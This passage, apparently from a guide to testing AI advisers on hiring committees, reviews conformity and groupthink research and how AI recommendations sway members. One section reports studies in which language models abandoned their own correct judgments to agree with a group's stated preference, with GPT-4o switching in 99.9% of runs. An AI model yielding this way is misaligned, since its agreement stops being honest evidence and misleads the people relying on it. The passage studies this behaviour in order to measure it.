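The participants in Bern also answered five political questions after hearing the confederates' answers. For example, 72% said that trade unions should have more power when the confederates had said yes, compared with 29% when the confederates had said no. The average difference over the five questions was 38 percentage points. This isn't comparable to the 33% for lines, which measures how far a group pulled people away from an answer they could see. The 38 points are the distance between people pulled towards yes and people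 pulled towards no. Without a third group that heard no answers, we can't tell how far people moved in either direction.

### Two reasons for giving way

Some of Asch's participants told him they had concluded that the group was right and they were wrong. Others went along so as not to spoil his results. Deutsch and Gerard (1955), in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, introduced the distinction between informational and normative influence to separate such cases. They noted that a person can also accept information from a computing machine, and that this could hardly count as normative influence "except in the most indirect sense". That was reasonable for the machines of 1955, but it is less obvious for an AI that chats with the committee under its own name.

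Normative influence should weaken when nobody can see who gave which answer. Deutsch and Gerard tested this with 101 students, who judged lines alongside three apparent participants. Some sat face to face with the others and answered aloud. The rest sat behind partitions and pressed buttons, while lights on a panel showed what the other three had supposedly chosen. The table gives the average number of times a student followed the others into an error, out of 24 opportunities.

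| Situation | Errors |
|---|---|
| Face to face | 7.1 |
| Anonymous | 5.9 |
| Anonymous, in a team competing for a prize | 12.5 |
| Anonymous, after writing their own answer on an erasable pad | 3.9 |
| Anonymous, after writing their own answer on paper | 1.4 |
| Face to face, after writing their own answer on paper | 1.7 |

Anonymity removed only about a sixth of the errors. The remaining 5.9 errors were not all due to informational influence, though, because many students had not realised that the others couldn't identify them. Offering theatre tickets to the five most accurate teams doubled the number of errors, even though it gave students a reason to answer according to what they saw. Seven of the 15 students in the competing teams said without prompting that they had felt an obligation to the others. A hiring committee is more like these teams than like Asch's strangers, because its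 members share a goal and a reputation.

The bottom half of the table matters most for measuring conformity. Students who first wrote their own answer on paper followed the others about a quarter as often as those who hadn't. Writing it on a pad that they then wiped clean, so that nobody else would know, still cut the errors by a third. Asking people for a private judgment beforehand therefore makes them less likely to change their minds, even though it is the obvious way to see whether they do.

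### Asking before, during and after

In the basic procedure, each member chooses a candidate three times. She first reads the files and records her choice privately. She then sees the AI's recommendation, joins the discussion and states a choice in front of her colleagues. Finally, she makes another private choice, knowing that her colleagues will never see it. The evaluator uses cases with a known best candidate, and in some of them the AI recommends the wrong one.

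Three measures follow from these answers:

rate of switching to wrong advice = times a member dropped a right answer for the AI's wrong one / times the member was right at first and the AI was wrong

rate of switching to right advice = times a member dropped a wrong answer for the AI's right one / times the member was wrong at first and the AI was right

public-private gap = times a member's public answer differed from her private answer afterwards / all cases

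The evaluator can calculate the switching rates from the public answers, which determine the committee's decision, and from the final private answers, which show whether people changed their minds. If a member supports the AI's candidate in public but returns to her original choice in private, normative influence is the likely reason. The gap between the public and private rates probably understates this influence, because people who have defended a choice in public may come to believe in it.

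Switching rates can show patterns that an overall agreement rate obscures. Suppose an evaluator tests two committees, each choosing between two candidates, and looks at 100 judgments from each committee in which the member's first answer differed from the AI's. In each set, the AI was right 50 times and wrong 50 times.

| | Committee A | Committee B |
|---|---|---|
| Switched when the AI was right | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
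| Switched when the AI was wrong | 10 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Agreed with the AI in the end | 50% | 50% |
| Right in the end | 80% | 20% |

Both committees agree with the AI half the time. The members of A can tell good advice from bad, while those of B accept bad advice and reject good advice, perhaps because the AI's arguments are most fluent when it is making something up. A committee that switched half the time regardless of the advice would also agree with the AI in 50% of these cases, and would be right in 50%. When a committee is as likely to switch for bad advice as for good, its members are responding to something other than the quality of the advice.

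People also change some answers just because they see the question again. A comparison group should therefore answer twice without advice, so that the evaluator can subtract its switching rate from that of the groups given advice. Some committees should skip the first private answer, so that the evaluator can find out how much giving one suppresses conformity. The evaluator can't measure switching in these committees, but can randomly give half of them a wrong recommendation and the other half none, and compare how often they choose the wrong candidate. Asch measured conformity in much the same way, without asking anyone for an answer beforehand.

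Private answers can't show why someone accepted the advice. A member may have followed the argument and found it sound, or she may have ignored it and trusted the AI because it is usually right. Both count as informational influence, but only the first leaves her able to spot a bad argument next time. Researchers can separate the two by giving the same recommendation to some members with reasons and to others without. They can also give members a new case that depends on the same argument, without the AI, and see whether they can apply it.

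### Machines in place of the majority

Researchers first tried Asch's method with robots and simple computer agents, and the results conflicted. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) reviews several of these studies and reports that Brandstetter and colleagues found no significant conformity to a group of robots, while Salomons and colleagues did find it with a different version of the task. In *Children conform, adults resist* (2018), Vollmer, Read and colleagues found that adults gave way to other people on a visual task but resisted robots, whereas children gave way to the robots. In *Mixing It Up* (2019), Hertz, Shaw and colleagues varied the proportion of humans and computers in the group, a design that would suit committees with several AI members.

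These machines could state an answer but not argue for it, so they are a poor guide to current assistants. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) review this work and note that people conformed less to robots than to humans on simple visual tasks, but that robots had more informational influence when the task was uncertain, such as judging someone's emotions. The second finding may also apply to choosing between job candidates, which is an uncertain task.

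Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment tested whether advice from several AIs sways people the way a majority does. They recruited 348 people through a Japanese crowdsourcing site and asked each to make 50 predictions of one kind: whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. Participants answered, saw the advice, and answered again. In the main study, 260 people had one, three or five AI advisers. The advisers were decision trees, a simple kind of statistical model, and GPT-4o only turned their reasons into sentences. Each adviser was right in exactly 35 of the 50 cases.

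Before seeing any advice, participants were right 64% of the time. After seeing advice on the income task, those with three advisers were right 73.7% of the time, and those with one 70.6%. Participants with three advisers also did better than those with one on the dating task, but there was no clear difference on the reoffending task. Participants with five advisers did not do clearly better than those with one on any task.

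Agreement among the advisers had a much larger effect on what people did. The next table shows how often participants with three advisers switched answers when most of the advisers disagreed with their first answer. Tsuchiya and Baba report how often people kept a right answer against wrong advice, so the table's switching rates for wrong advice are 100% minus those figures.

| | All three agreed, advice right | All three agreed, advice wrong | Two against one, advice right | Two against one, advice wrong |
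|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 79% | 46% | 40% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 58% | 31% | 25% |
| Dating | 59% | 68% | 37% | 35% |

People switched about twice as often when the advisers were unanimous, and they switched almost as readily to wrong advice as to right. For reoffending and dating, they followed a unanimous panel slightly more often when it was wrong than when it was right. These small differences mean little because they are averages over people who each saw only a few such cases. Still, participants showed hardly any sign of being able to tell good advice from bad when they disagreed with it.

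With five AI advisers, one dissenter reduced switching from 67% to 38% on the reoffending task and from 65% to 42% on the dating task. Switching also fell on the income task, from 88% to 74%, but chance could explain that drop. A dissenting AI therefore seems to reduce conformity, as an ally did in Asch's experiments, but by much less. When the advisers split three to two, people lost confidence and their second answers were no more accurate than their first.

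Tsuchiya and Baba did not assign unanimity at random. The advisers agreed when a case looked clear-cut to all of them, and unanimous advisers were more often right. Following them was therefore usually sensible, so the results don't show that unanimity made people gullible. More agreement also meant more explanations on the same side, so the study can't show whether people were swayed by the number of advisers or by hearing three arguments. An evaluator could separate these effects by showing everyone the same single explanation and randomly varying how many AIs supposedly support it.

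This experiment probably involved little normative influence. Participants sat alone at a computer, and when asked whether the AI had pressured them, their ratings averaged between 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6. Another 88 people received the advice from AIs with names, faces and a conversational tone, and these additions changed neither accuracy nor switching.

A chat gives the AIs more opportunity to argue for their position. In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee and Lee (2026) had 127 people discuss factual claims and policy preferences with three GPT-4o agents. For some participants, all three agents disagreed with them throughout. For others, one agent disagreed and two supported them. In a third version, the two supporters joined the dissenter one at a time. Participants rated their opinion from −50 to +50 and their confidence from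 0 to 100 at the start and after each of four rounds.

On factual claims, people who faced three opposing agents changed their opinions fastest and furthest. Here too, the three agents gave three sets of arguments, so the result doesn't separate group pressure from persuasion. People who watched the agents change sides ended up 0.77 standard deviations more confident than those who faced one steady dissenter, although some of the people who saw the changes suspected that the agents were following a script. Lee and Lee's clearest results concern how far opinions moved, regardless of direction. That can mislead, because some participants became more committed to their original view after checking the agents' claims. An evaluator who wants to measure conformity should count movement towards the AI's position separately from movement away from it.

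### Spoken and written answers

*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) compared public with private answers, which none of the experiments above did. The study had 165 participants in Russia and used 18 moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. A control group answered without hearing anyone else's answers. The others first heard answers that, in 12 of the dilemmas, went against the control group's usual choice. These answers came from six confederates on a video call in one condition and from a supposed AI, actually recordings of a synthetic voice, in another. In the third condition, the same voice added a sentence or two of ethical reasoning. Participants said their answer aloud and then entered an answer on an individual form.

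| | Conformity index (lower means more conformity) | Spoken and written answers differed |
|---|---|---|
| Six people | 1.12 | 56.2% |
| AI with reasons | 1.23 | 2.6% |
| AI without reasons | 1.56 | 0.8% |

By the index, an AI that gave reasons influenced people about as much as six humans did, and significantly more than an AI that gave only an answer. But more than half of the answers people said aloud in front of the six humans did not match what they then wrote down. With the AI, people almost always wrote what they had said. One participant explained the difference by saying, "what is AI going to do to me? A crowd might judge me."

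Venerina and colleagues conclude that the AI's reasoning changed people's moral judgments, while the human majority mostly changed what they said. The gap of 56% is strong evidence for the claim about the majority, but the evidence for the claim about the AI is weaker. Participants didn't record a private answer before hearing the advice, so it's impossible to tell which of them changed their minds, and people who have just said an answer aloud may write down the same one to be consistent. The AI's reasons could have persuaded people, or could have made it seem competent enough to defer to.

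The comparison between humans and AI is also uneven, because it compares one AI with six people who gave no reasons. A single person might have produced as small a gap as the AI did. A fairer test would use the same number of voices in every condition and independently vary whether they are human or AI and whether they give reasons. An evaluator who wants switching rates would need cases other than moral dilemmas, which have no agreed answer.

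Even if nobody on a committee fears the AI, it may still create normative pressure when colleagues are watching, because members who reject the AI's advice may also be rejecting their colleagues' advice.

### When one member carries the AI's view to the others

Suppose that one of three committee members reads the AI's recommendation before the meeting, finds it convincing and argues for it as her own view. The other two respect her judgment and agree. All three votes now depend on the AI's answer, even though the other two gave way to her rather than to the AI, and a log of who used it would show only one user. Similarly, some of Asch's participants joined the majority even though they suspected that its members were "sheep" following whoever had answered first.

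Watching someone else be persuaded may itself influence people. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* describes an experiment by Kaneko and colleagues in which people changed their liking for a topic more after watching a robot persuade another agent than after the robot tried to persuade them directly. An evaluator can test whether the same holds when a colleague is persuaded, which is still an open question.

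The most reliable test is to control who sees the AI's answer, which is wrong in some of the cases. In some committees nobody sees it, in others one randomly chosen member does, and in the rest everyone does. The evaluator looks only at the members who never saw it. Suppose they choose the wrong candidate in 5% of cases when nobody has seen the AI's answer, and in 15% when one colleague has. The increase of ten percentage points came through that colleague.

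Comparing cases by what the informed member argued can overstate her influence. In the same invented data, the others might choose the wrong candidate 30% of the time when she argued for that person and 5% when she didn't. But she will have argued for the wrong candidate mainly in cases where that candidate looked good, and the others might have preferred the same person anyway. The comparison between randomly assigned committees avoids this problem.

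Many employers will give every member access to the AI, so the evaluator needs to use timing to separate the AI's influence from the members' influence on each other. Each member records a private choice after reading the files, another after seeing the AI's answer alone, and a third after the discussion. A change between the first and second choices comes from the AI, and a change between the second and third comes from the discussion. The transcript shows who first spoke for the AI's candidate and whether they mentioned the AI. If members usually move after that first speech, it is worth repeating the test with a different person speaking first. Recording three private choices will make members more independent than usual, so the test will tend to underestimate both influences.

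People's wording can also indicate whom they are giving way to. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) had groups of people and AI agents describe the same abstract shape over 40 rounds, with new random partners in each round. They measured how much each participant took up a partner's wording (adoption) and how much each kept their own (persistence). When agents running on the open model Qwen2.5-VL-32B made up a third of the participants, they contributed 60.7% of the words in the group's final vocabulary. People at first resisted wording from partners they thought were AI, but gave way as that wording came closer to what the whole group was saying.

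In a committee, the evaluator could have the AI use an unusual but harmless phrase for each candidate and record who repeats it and in what order. A member who never opened the AI's answer but uses its phrase got it from a colleague. This shows that the wording spread, but it doesn't show that anyone's judgment changed. The shape in Chen and colleagues' study had no correct description, and people can repeat a phrase to disagree with it.

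### When the AI gives way

People also influence the AI. In *Who Has the Final Say?*, Arlinghaus, Kenneweg and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o pairs of applicants for a job as a long-haul pilot. The model first picked the better-suited applicant, then chose one to hire. Without other opinions, it switched applicants between the two steps in 1.3% of about 1,200 runs. When the researchers told it that all eight other members of its group preferred the other applicant, it switched in 99.9% of runs (1,134 of 1,135). When they told it that a single partner disagreed, it switched in 40.2%.

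The opponents supplied no arguments and no new facts. The model gave way even when the choice was not close. When the group objected, it abandoned an applicant who had won at least 99% of comparisons in the runs without other opinions. Its stated certainty averaged 4.7 out of 5 when the eight agreed with it, compared with 3.9 when it judged alone. A committee might mistake that extra confidence for extra evidence, although it came only from the members' own agreement.

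Newer results suggest that this varies a great deal. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models on nine sets of questions with correct answers, including a text version of Asch's line-comparison task. Each model saw the same wrong answer from seven other participants. On average, the models switched from their own answer to the wrong one in 13.3% of trials, and in 6.7% when told to reason first. One small model, Llama-3.2-3B, switched in 40.8% of trials, but no other model exceeded 16.9%.

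The models also followed a wrong majority more often when its members were labelled as AI assistants (17.4% of trials) than when they were labelled as human (11.8%). An ally did not reduce the models' conformity as it did for Asch's participants. Conformity stayed at about 16% when one member of the model's own group gave the right answer against the rest of that group, and conformity to the model's own group rose to 21.4% when the right answer came from an outsider. Asking the models to reason before answering removed most of these effects.

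The 99.9% and 13.3% figures come from different kinds of tasks, so the drop between them shouldn't be read as progress between generations of models. GPT-4o was choosing between applicants, a task with no correct answer, where deferring to a group is easier to justify. The researchers also hadn't reminded it of anything that could prove the group wrong. The other models were answering questions about science and logic. An employer can't assume that either figure applies to its own assistant and has to test the assistant on hiring cases.

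An invented example illustrates the danger of a yielding assistant. A committee chooses between two candidates and is right in 70 of 100 cases. An AI that judges independently is right 80% of the time, whether or not the committee is, so it objects to 24 of the committee's 30 mistakes and 14 of its 70 right decisions. The two agree in the other 62 cases, and the committee is right in 56 of these (90%), compared with 70% overall, so this AI's agreement is useful evidence that the committee is right.

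Suppose instead that the AI sees the committee's choice first and gives in nine times out of ten when it would have disagreed. It then objects to only 2.4 of the committee's 30 mistakes. The two agree in about 96 of the 100 cases, and the committee is right in 69 of those, or 71%. The committee was already right 70% of the time before it asked, so the AI's agreement is almost no evidence that the committee's choice is correct. The AI would still score 80% on a test in which it works alone, because its knowledge hasn't changed.

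Arlinghaus and colleagues recommend asking the AI for its judgment before it sees anyone else's opinion. An evaluator can do this by having one copy of the AI read only the files and record its answer before the discussion, while another copy takes part. The difference between the recorded answer and what the AI says in the meeting shows how much the discussion changed its judgment. The evaluator can also calculate the two switching rates for the AI, treating the committee's majority opinion as the advice.

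An AI should change its answer when a team member gives it relevant new information, so a low rate of change isn't necessarily good. The evaluator can run each case several times with the same files, adding only the members' votes in one version, a new and relevant fact in another, and both in a third. A good assistant changes its answer in response to the fact but not to the votes alone. This test needs no human participants, so an employer can repeat it whenever the supplier updates the model.

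## Testing for groupthink

Groupthink occurs when a whole committee's wish to agree overrides its judgment, whereas a conformity test measures how often individual members give way. Before testing for groupthink, an evaluator needs to know which parts of the theory are supported by evidence.

### Janis's causal chain

Janis set out his theory in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972) and revised it ten years later. In his account, certain conditions make members seek agreement above all else. This produces symptoms, which lead to defects in how the group decides, and those defects make a bad outcome more likely.

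Janis thought the most important condition for groupthink was cohesion, meaning that members like each other and value belonging to the group. But he thought the group also had to have structural faults or be under stress. Structural faults include isolation from outside opinion, a leader who announces a preference early, a lack of methodical procedures, and members with similar backgrounds. Stress can come from an outside threat, a recent failure, or a very difficult or morally awkward decision.

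Janis listed eight symptoms of groupthink. Members overrate the group by believing it can't fail and never questioning its morality. They close their minds by explaining away warnings and stereotyping opponents as weak or stupid. The other four symptoms are pressures towards uniformity: members censor their own doubts, take silence for agreement, accuse dissenters of disloyalty, and act as "mindguards" who keep unwelcome information from the others.

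The group's decision-making then shows several defects. The group considers few alternatives, doesn't examine its objectives or the risks of its favourite, and never returns to options it rejected early. It searches poorly for information, attends mainly to facts that support its choice, and makes no plan for failure. For example, a committee of old friends whose last hire left after two months meets to choose a new one. The chair opens the meeting by praising one candidate. A member who is worried about the candidate's references says nothing, and nobody asks what the team will do if the new hire leaves too.

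### The evidence for and against

Besides the Bay of Pigs, Janis's case studies included the failure to anticipate the attack on Pearl Harbor and the escalation of the Vietnam War. His most useful comparison was with the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, when largely the same people as at the Bay of Pigs decided far more carefully. President Kennedy invited outside experts, divided the advisers into smaller groups, and stayed away from meetings so that his own opinion wouldn't steer them. These procedures may well explain the improvement. But the advisers had also failed humiliatingly eighteen months earlier, and that could have taught them caution, although in Janis's theory it should have made groupthink more likely.

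Other researchers found the same pattern elsewhere. Esser and Lindoerfer analysed the 1986 decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger and found clear signs of Janis's conditions. Jack Eaton found all eight symptoms at Marks & Spencer and British Airways in the 1990s, though he worked from press releases, which tend to sound confident even when the board has doubts. All these studies share the weakness that researchers chose the cases because they had ended badly, and knew the outcome when they looked for symptoms. They had no matching sample of close-knit groups that agreed quickly and were right.

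New records can also change the conclusions drawn from a case. In 1998 Roderick Kramer re-examined the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions using evidence released since Janis wrote. He concluded that Kennedy and Johnson had consulted outsiders more than Janis suggested and relied more on their own judgment than on any consensus among their advisers.

Experiments only partly support the theory. When Park reviewed the research in 1990, he found 16 empirical studies, and none showed a significant main effect of cohesion. In 1985, Leana had tested whether cohesion interacts with the leader's style and found that it did not. McCauley's 1989 analysis gave more support to the rest of the theory. Isolation, similar backgrounds and a leader who promoted a preferred option all predicted groupthink, but cohesion and stress did not.

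Findings conflict on whether powerful members make groupthink more likely. Fodor and Smith found in 1982 that leaders who strongly wanted power created an atmosphere more prone to groupthink. But in 1985, Callaway, Marriott and Esser found that groups with highly dominant members made better decisions, took longer over them, and agreed and disagreed more openly. Dominant members who argue may affect a group differently from leaders who discourage argument. Some supposed symptoms of groupthink may also be harmless. Choi and Kim reported in 1999 that groups whose members believed in their own moral superiority tended to perform better.

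Ramon Aldag and Sally Fuller made the broadest criticism in *Beyond Fiasco* (1993). They argued that Janis had generalised from a small and restricted sample, and that later research gave no convincing support for groupthink as a single phenomenon. They also objected that his terms assumed a fault, since a researcher who looks for "too few alternatives" has already decided that the number is too low. Their own model uses "number of alternatives", which can be high or low and can help or harm. It also includes office politics, such as whether members expect to work together again or have a private interest in the result.

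Defenders of the theory can reply that the experiments never tested it fairly, because groups of strangers lack the cohesion of a cabinet. Janis had also said that cohesion matters only in combination with other conditions, and that a close-knit group whose norms encourage criticism is safe from groupthink. This defence is reasonable, but it limits the theory to rare groups under rare conditions, which makes it of little use for testing an ordinary hiring committee.

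In 2005, Robert Baron defended Janis's symptoms of groupthink but gave up his conditions for it. He argued that self-censorship and false consensus are much more common than Janis thought and don't need cohesion or a crisis. He thought they can arise whenever members identify with the group, a norm has emerged, and people lack confidence in their own judgment. This would explain why experimenters who varied cohesion found so little effect, and it makes ordinary committees worth testing for these symptoms.

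Research supports the individual symptoms and defects better than the theory that connects them. Among the proposed conditions for groupthink, isolation and similar backgrounds have the most consistent support, the evidence on leadership is mixed, and the evidence for cohesion is poor.

An AI could affect both of the better-supported conditions. Members who ask an assistant their questions may stop asking colleagues outside the committee, which leaves them more isolated. An evaluator can measure this by counting how many outsiders the committee consults. Members who all begin with the same AI summary may also think more alike, which the evaluator can check by comparing the notes they write before they meet. An AI adviser that gives its recommendation at the start also resembles a leader who announces a preference early. To test whether the timing matters, the evaluator can give half the committees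 the recommendation before the discussion and half after every member has spoken for a candidate.

### Five things to count

Using a questionnaire to add up the eight symptoms into one groupthink score makes sense only if they rise and fall together, and the evidence that they do is weak. If an AI leads a committee to consider more candidates but also makes the junior member keep quiet, the two changes could cancel out in the total, and the employer would see no effect. It is better to measure and report each component separately.

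| Component | What to record | How the AI can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Alternatives seriously discussed | Candidates for whom members gave at least one reason for and one against | It lists every candidate, but members discuss only one |
| Time to first agreement | Messages members sent before most of them backed the same candidate | Members wait for its messages, so minutes mislead |
| Objections voiced | Different reasons members gave against the leading candidate | It does all the objecting |
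| Unvoiced doubts | Doubts that members reported privately but never raised | Members tell a private assistant instead of the committee |
| Plans for failure | Plans that name a warning sign and a response | It writes a plan that nobody discusses |

The evaluator should count people's contributions separately from the AI's, as with the facts in a hidden profile. If the AI raises all the objections, the evaluator has no evidence that any team member is still looking for faults.

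Unvoiced doubts are the closest of the five to what Janis meant by self-censorship, and the only one that a transcript can't supply. Immediately after the decision, each member privately lists any doubts about the chosen candidate, using the same kind of private answer as in a conformity test. The evaluator then looks for each doubt in the transcript:

share of doubts unvoiced = doubts reported privately but never raised / all doubts reported privately

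If three members list eight doubts and the transcript contains six of them, the share of unvoiced doubts is 25%. The evaluator should also report the number of doubts, since one unvoiced doubt out of two gives a higher share than three out of eight. Members must make the list before anyone learns how the decision turned out, because people can easily remember having had doubts about a choice that failed.

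Early agreement is harder to interpret, because a committee should agree quickly when one candidate is plainly the best. The evaluator can construct easy cases, where the best candidate is obvious and has no hidden weakness, and hard cases, where a candidate who looks just as good has a serious flaw that members will find only if they compare two documents. A careful committee might send 15 messages before it agrees on an easy case and 40 on a hard one. If the figures with an AI are 10 and 35, the committee has become faster without becoming less careful. If they are 10 and 12, it no longer distinguishes hard cases from easy ones.

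### Why agreement is not a symptom

An evaluator can learn very little from a rise in agreement after a team starts using an AI. In the hiring experiment by Córdova and colleagues, the GPT-5 facilitator increased both agreement and correct decisions. A committee whose members share what they know and find the best candidate will also end up unanimous, so an evaluator who counted unanimity as a symptom of groupthink would have recorded this success as a failure.

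*Coordinating Minds*, a randomised trial with undergraduates, points the other way. Teams solved a structured problem in an online chat, with or without an AI teammate. Teams with the AI agreed more on their final solutions, but members of human-only teams reported learning significantly more from each other and considering ideas more inclusively. This is closer to what Janis feared, but it rests on what students said about their teams, and members' impressions have been unreliable in other experiments. Students with an AI teammate may also have felt that they learned less from each other because the AI supplied some of the ideas.

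A team in the trial may therefore have dropped ideas too early, or it may have needed less debate because the AI's solution was good. Counting the alternatives that members discussed and checking what happened to each person's ideas would both help to distinguish these explanations. If the AI's suggestion drew three replies and a student's suggestion drew none, the team agreed without considering the student's idea.

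### An AI that argues against the group

Janis recommended that at least one member at each meeting act as devil's advocate, a person who argues against the prevailing view whether or not they believe the argument. The role has two known drawbacks. People are less persuasive when they argue for something they don't believe, and they may worry that colleagues will hold the objections against them. Giving the role to an AI removes the second drawback, since an AI doesn't have a reputation among colleagues to protect.

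In an early test, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, had online groups predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each person first made a private prediction. The group then saw the prediction of a statistical model called RiskComp and discussed the case. The majority of members' final predictions became the group's decision. The researchers had trained RiskComp on data that left out Black defendants with few earlier crimes. It was right in 66% of test cases overall, but in only 48% of cases with those defendants.

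A second AI, running on GPT-3.5-turbo, played devil's advocate in some groups. It argued either against RiskComp or against the group's majority. In each version, it either asked a few critical questions at the start or took part in the whole discussion and answered members' arguments.

The version that argued against RiskComp throughout the discussion significantly improved appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. The improvement came mainly from cases like those in RiskComp's training data, so it was less evident where RiskComp did no better than a coin toss. Arguing against the majority had no significant effect on appropriate reliance.

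There were only two possible predictions, so when the majority agreed with RiskComp, arguing against either target supported the same answer. When they disagreed, arguing against one meant supporting the other. The difference in results between the two targets must therefore come from the cases where they disagreed or from how the AI worded its challenge. People might check a machine's prediction when told that it may be wrong, but defend themselves when told that they are wrong.

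Members of the groups that performed best rated their own performance and teamwork lowest. An employer that chose among the four designs by asking members which meetings had gone well would have rejected the most accurate design.

### Dissent when some members have power over others

A junior member of a hiring committee may depend on the people she disagrees with. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) recreated this dependence in an experiment with 48 people in South Korea, reported in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*. Each of the 12 groups had three "seniors" and one "junior", assigned at random. The seniors would decide whether the junior received a quarter of the promised payment, but everyone was paid the same in the end. The groups chose an employee to promote and a contractor to hire. The instructions led seniors to prefer a safe option and juniors an ambitious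 one, so the junior began each discussion outnumbered three to one.

Every group did one task without AI and one with a devil's advocate running on GPT-4o. After every eight messages, it acknowledged the majority's view and then questioned it. The table shows average ratings on a seven-point scale.

| | Juniors without AI | Juniors with AI | Seniors without AI | Seniors with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
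| Safe to speak up | 3.67 | 4.08 | 5.94 | 6.17 |
| Satisfied with the process | 3.92 | 4.68 | 5.50 | 5.84 |
| Satisfied with the decision | 4.08 | 4.96 | 5.72 | 6.19 |

Both measures of satisfaction rose significantly for juniors and seniors. The rise in juniors' sense of safety could be due to chance, and so could a small rise in workload. One junior said that with the AI there, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion." A senior found the AI's questions useful at first but increasingly ignored them.

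The same researchers then tried to help the junior more directly. In the larger experiment reported in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), 96 people formed 24 groups. Half the groups had only the devil's advocate. In the other half, the junior could also send the AI private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own. The AI mixed these with counterarguments it generated itself so that the seniors couldn't tell that any came from a person. Only the junior knew about this channel.

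The private channel was meant to protect juniors, but it made them feel worse. Their ratings of how safe they felt averaged 3.17 with the channel, compared with 4.25 without AI. They also felt more marginalised (4.42 against 3.46) and less satisfied with the experience (2.92 against 3.79). They wrote somewhat longer contributions, but the increase was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The interviews suggest that juniors felt worse because seniors dismissed the messages for coming from an AI, and the junior had to watch them ignore her argument without being able to say it was hers. She also had to wait up to eight messages for the AI to post it.

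The two papers probably use data from the same 12 groups, so they are not independent tests of the devil's advocate. In both, juniors' average rating of safety with the AI's counterarguments is 4.08, with a standard deviation of 2.15, and some interview remarks match almost word for word. If the groups are the same, the evidence for the devil's advocate comes from 12 juniors and the evidence against the private channel from 12 others. Those other juniors would have started with an average rating of about 4.8 for safety without AI, which makes their drop to 3.17 look even larger.

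Neither version is known to have improved a decision. About 80% of the groups' choices in the 2026 experiment matched the seniors' preference, and the tasks had no correct answer, so the seniors may have been right to insist. An AI that makes a junior feel less alone while the seniors decide as before could even prolong a poor process, because nobody complains about it. An evaluator can learn more by giving the junior a fact that reveals the best candidate, then checking whether the fact reached the discussion, whether a senior took it up, and whether it changed the vote.

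Researchers should also tell everyone in the test about the private channel, as an employer would have to. The seniors might then take the AI's messages more seriously, but they might also guess who wrote them, which would not be hard in a group with one junior.

### Assigned and authentic dissent

Chiang and colleagues review research on human groups which found that dissent works best when the dissenter believes it, and that people playing devil's advocate find this hard to imitate. They hoped that a language model could present "genuine opposing viewpoints", but an AI that opposes the group because it was instructed to is also playing a role. The seniors in the Korean experiment noticed that the AI's position shifted with the group's, and they gave its arguments less weight.

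Group members have some reason to give a devil's advocate's objection less weight than a sincere colleague's. Suppose that a committee picks the right candidate in 70 of 100 cases. A sincere colleague objects to 12 of the 30 wrong choices and 7 of the 70 right ones. When she objects, the committee is wrong in 12 of 19 cases, or 63%, so her objection is a good reason to reconsider. A devil's advocate objects in all 100 cases, and the committee is wrong in 30% of them, so the fact that it objected doesn't make an error any more likely. Members can benefit only by reading its argument carefully.

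An AI could dissent more credibly if it judged the candidates before the meeting and objected only when it disagreed. To test this, an evaluator can compare it with an AI that always objects, using cases where both would oppose the committee's choice and having both post the same argument. The evaluator tells half the committees that the AI always objects, and the other half that it objects only when it disagrees. If the second half reconsider more often, and do so mainly when the AI is right, authenticity matters for AI dissent too. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) points out that research on AI devil's advocates in teams has concentrated on tasks with checkable answers, so some of the cases should have no single right answer.

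Another approach is to strengthen the disagreement people already have. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind and MIT randomly assigned 1,173 Americans to 391 small groups. Before the discussion, some participants reflected on the question with a chatbot that asked about their views without steering them, some reflected without help, and some did not reflect. The researchers then rated the discussions with the Discourse Quality Index, a coding scheme for how well people justify their own positions and how they treat other people's positions.

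Discussions held after people reflected with the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than those with no reflection and 0.27 higher than those after unaided reflection. Participants also reported more empathy towards people who disagreed with them. The effect was largest in groups that disagreed, which limits the chatbot's value against groupthink. It would probably help least in a committee whose members all start out favouring the same candidate, which is the kind of group that most needs help. The index measures how people argue, so a group could score well and still make a bad decision.

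### Early agreement without social pressure

All these remedies assume that somebody in the group has a doubt, or would have one if the pressure eased. *Collective Bias Emerges Even from Rational Social Learning* (Gao and Bai, 2025) showed that a group can settle on a favourite too early even if nobody is holding anything back.

In each round of the experiments, ten managers each hired from one of ten groups of candidates and learned whether their hire had succeeded. Some managers saw only their own results, while others saw everyone's choices and results, complete and unaltered. In one version, one group of candidates was better than the rest, and in the other, all ten groups were equally good.

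The first managers were computer programs that updated their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Their best estimate for each group was

estimated success rate = (successes + 1) / (hires + 2)

For each group, a program drew a random value from the range of success rates consistent with its evidence about that group, then hired from the group with the highest value. When the program had little evidence about a group, the range was wide, so the group sometimes got the highest value and another chance. As evidence accumulated, the range narrowed, and the program hired less and less often from groups that looked slightly worse than the others.

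Suppose that hires from groups A and B both succeed half the time, and that the ten managers have together made 20 hires from each group. By luck, 12 of the hires from A succeeded and 8 of those from B. Managers who share their results all estimate 59% for A and 41% for B, so they all lean towards A. Few of them then hire from B, so the low estimate for B goes uncorrected. Managers who see only their own results have had different luck, so some lean towards A and others towards B, and hires across the company stay fairly evenly split.

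Gao and Bai repeated the experiment with GPT-4o agents and with 2,000 people, who earned bonuses for successful hires from groups that differed only in the colour of an icon. They measured how evenly the hires were spread with a quantity called entropy:

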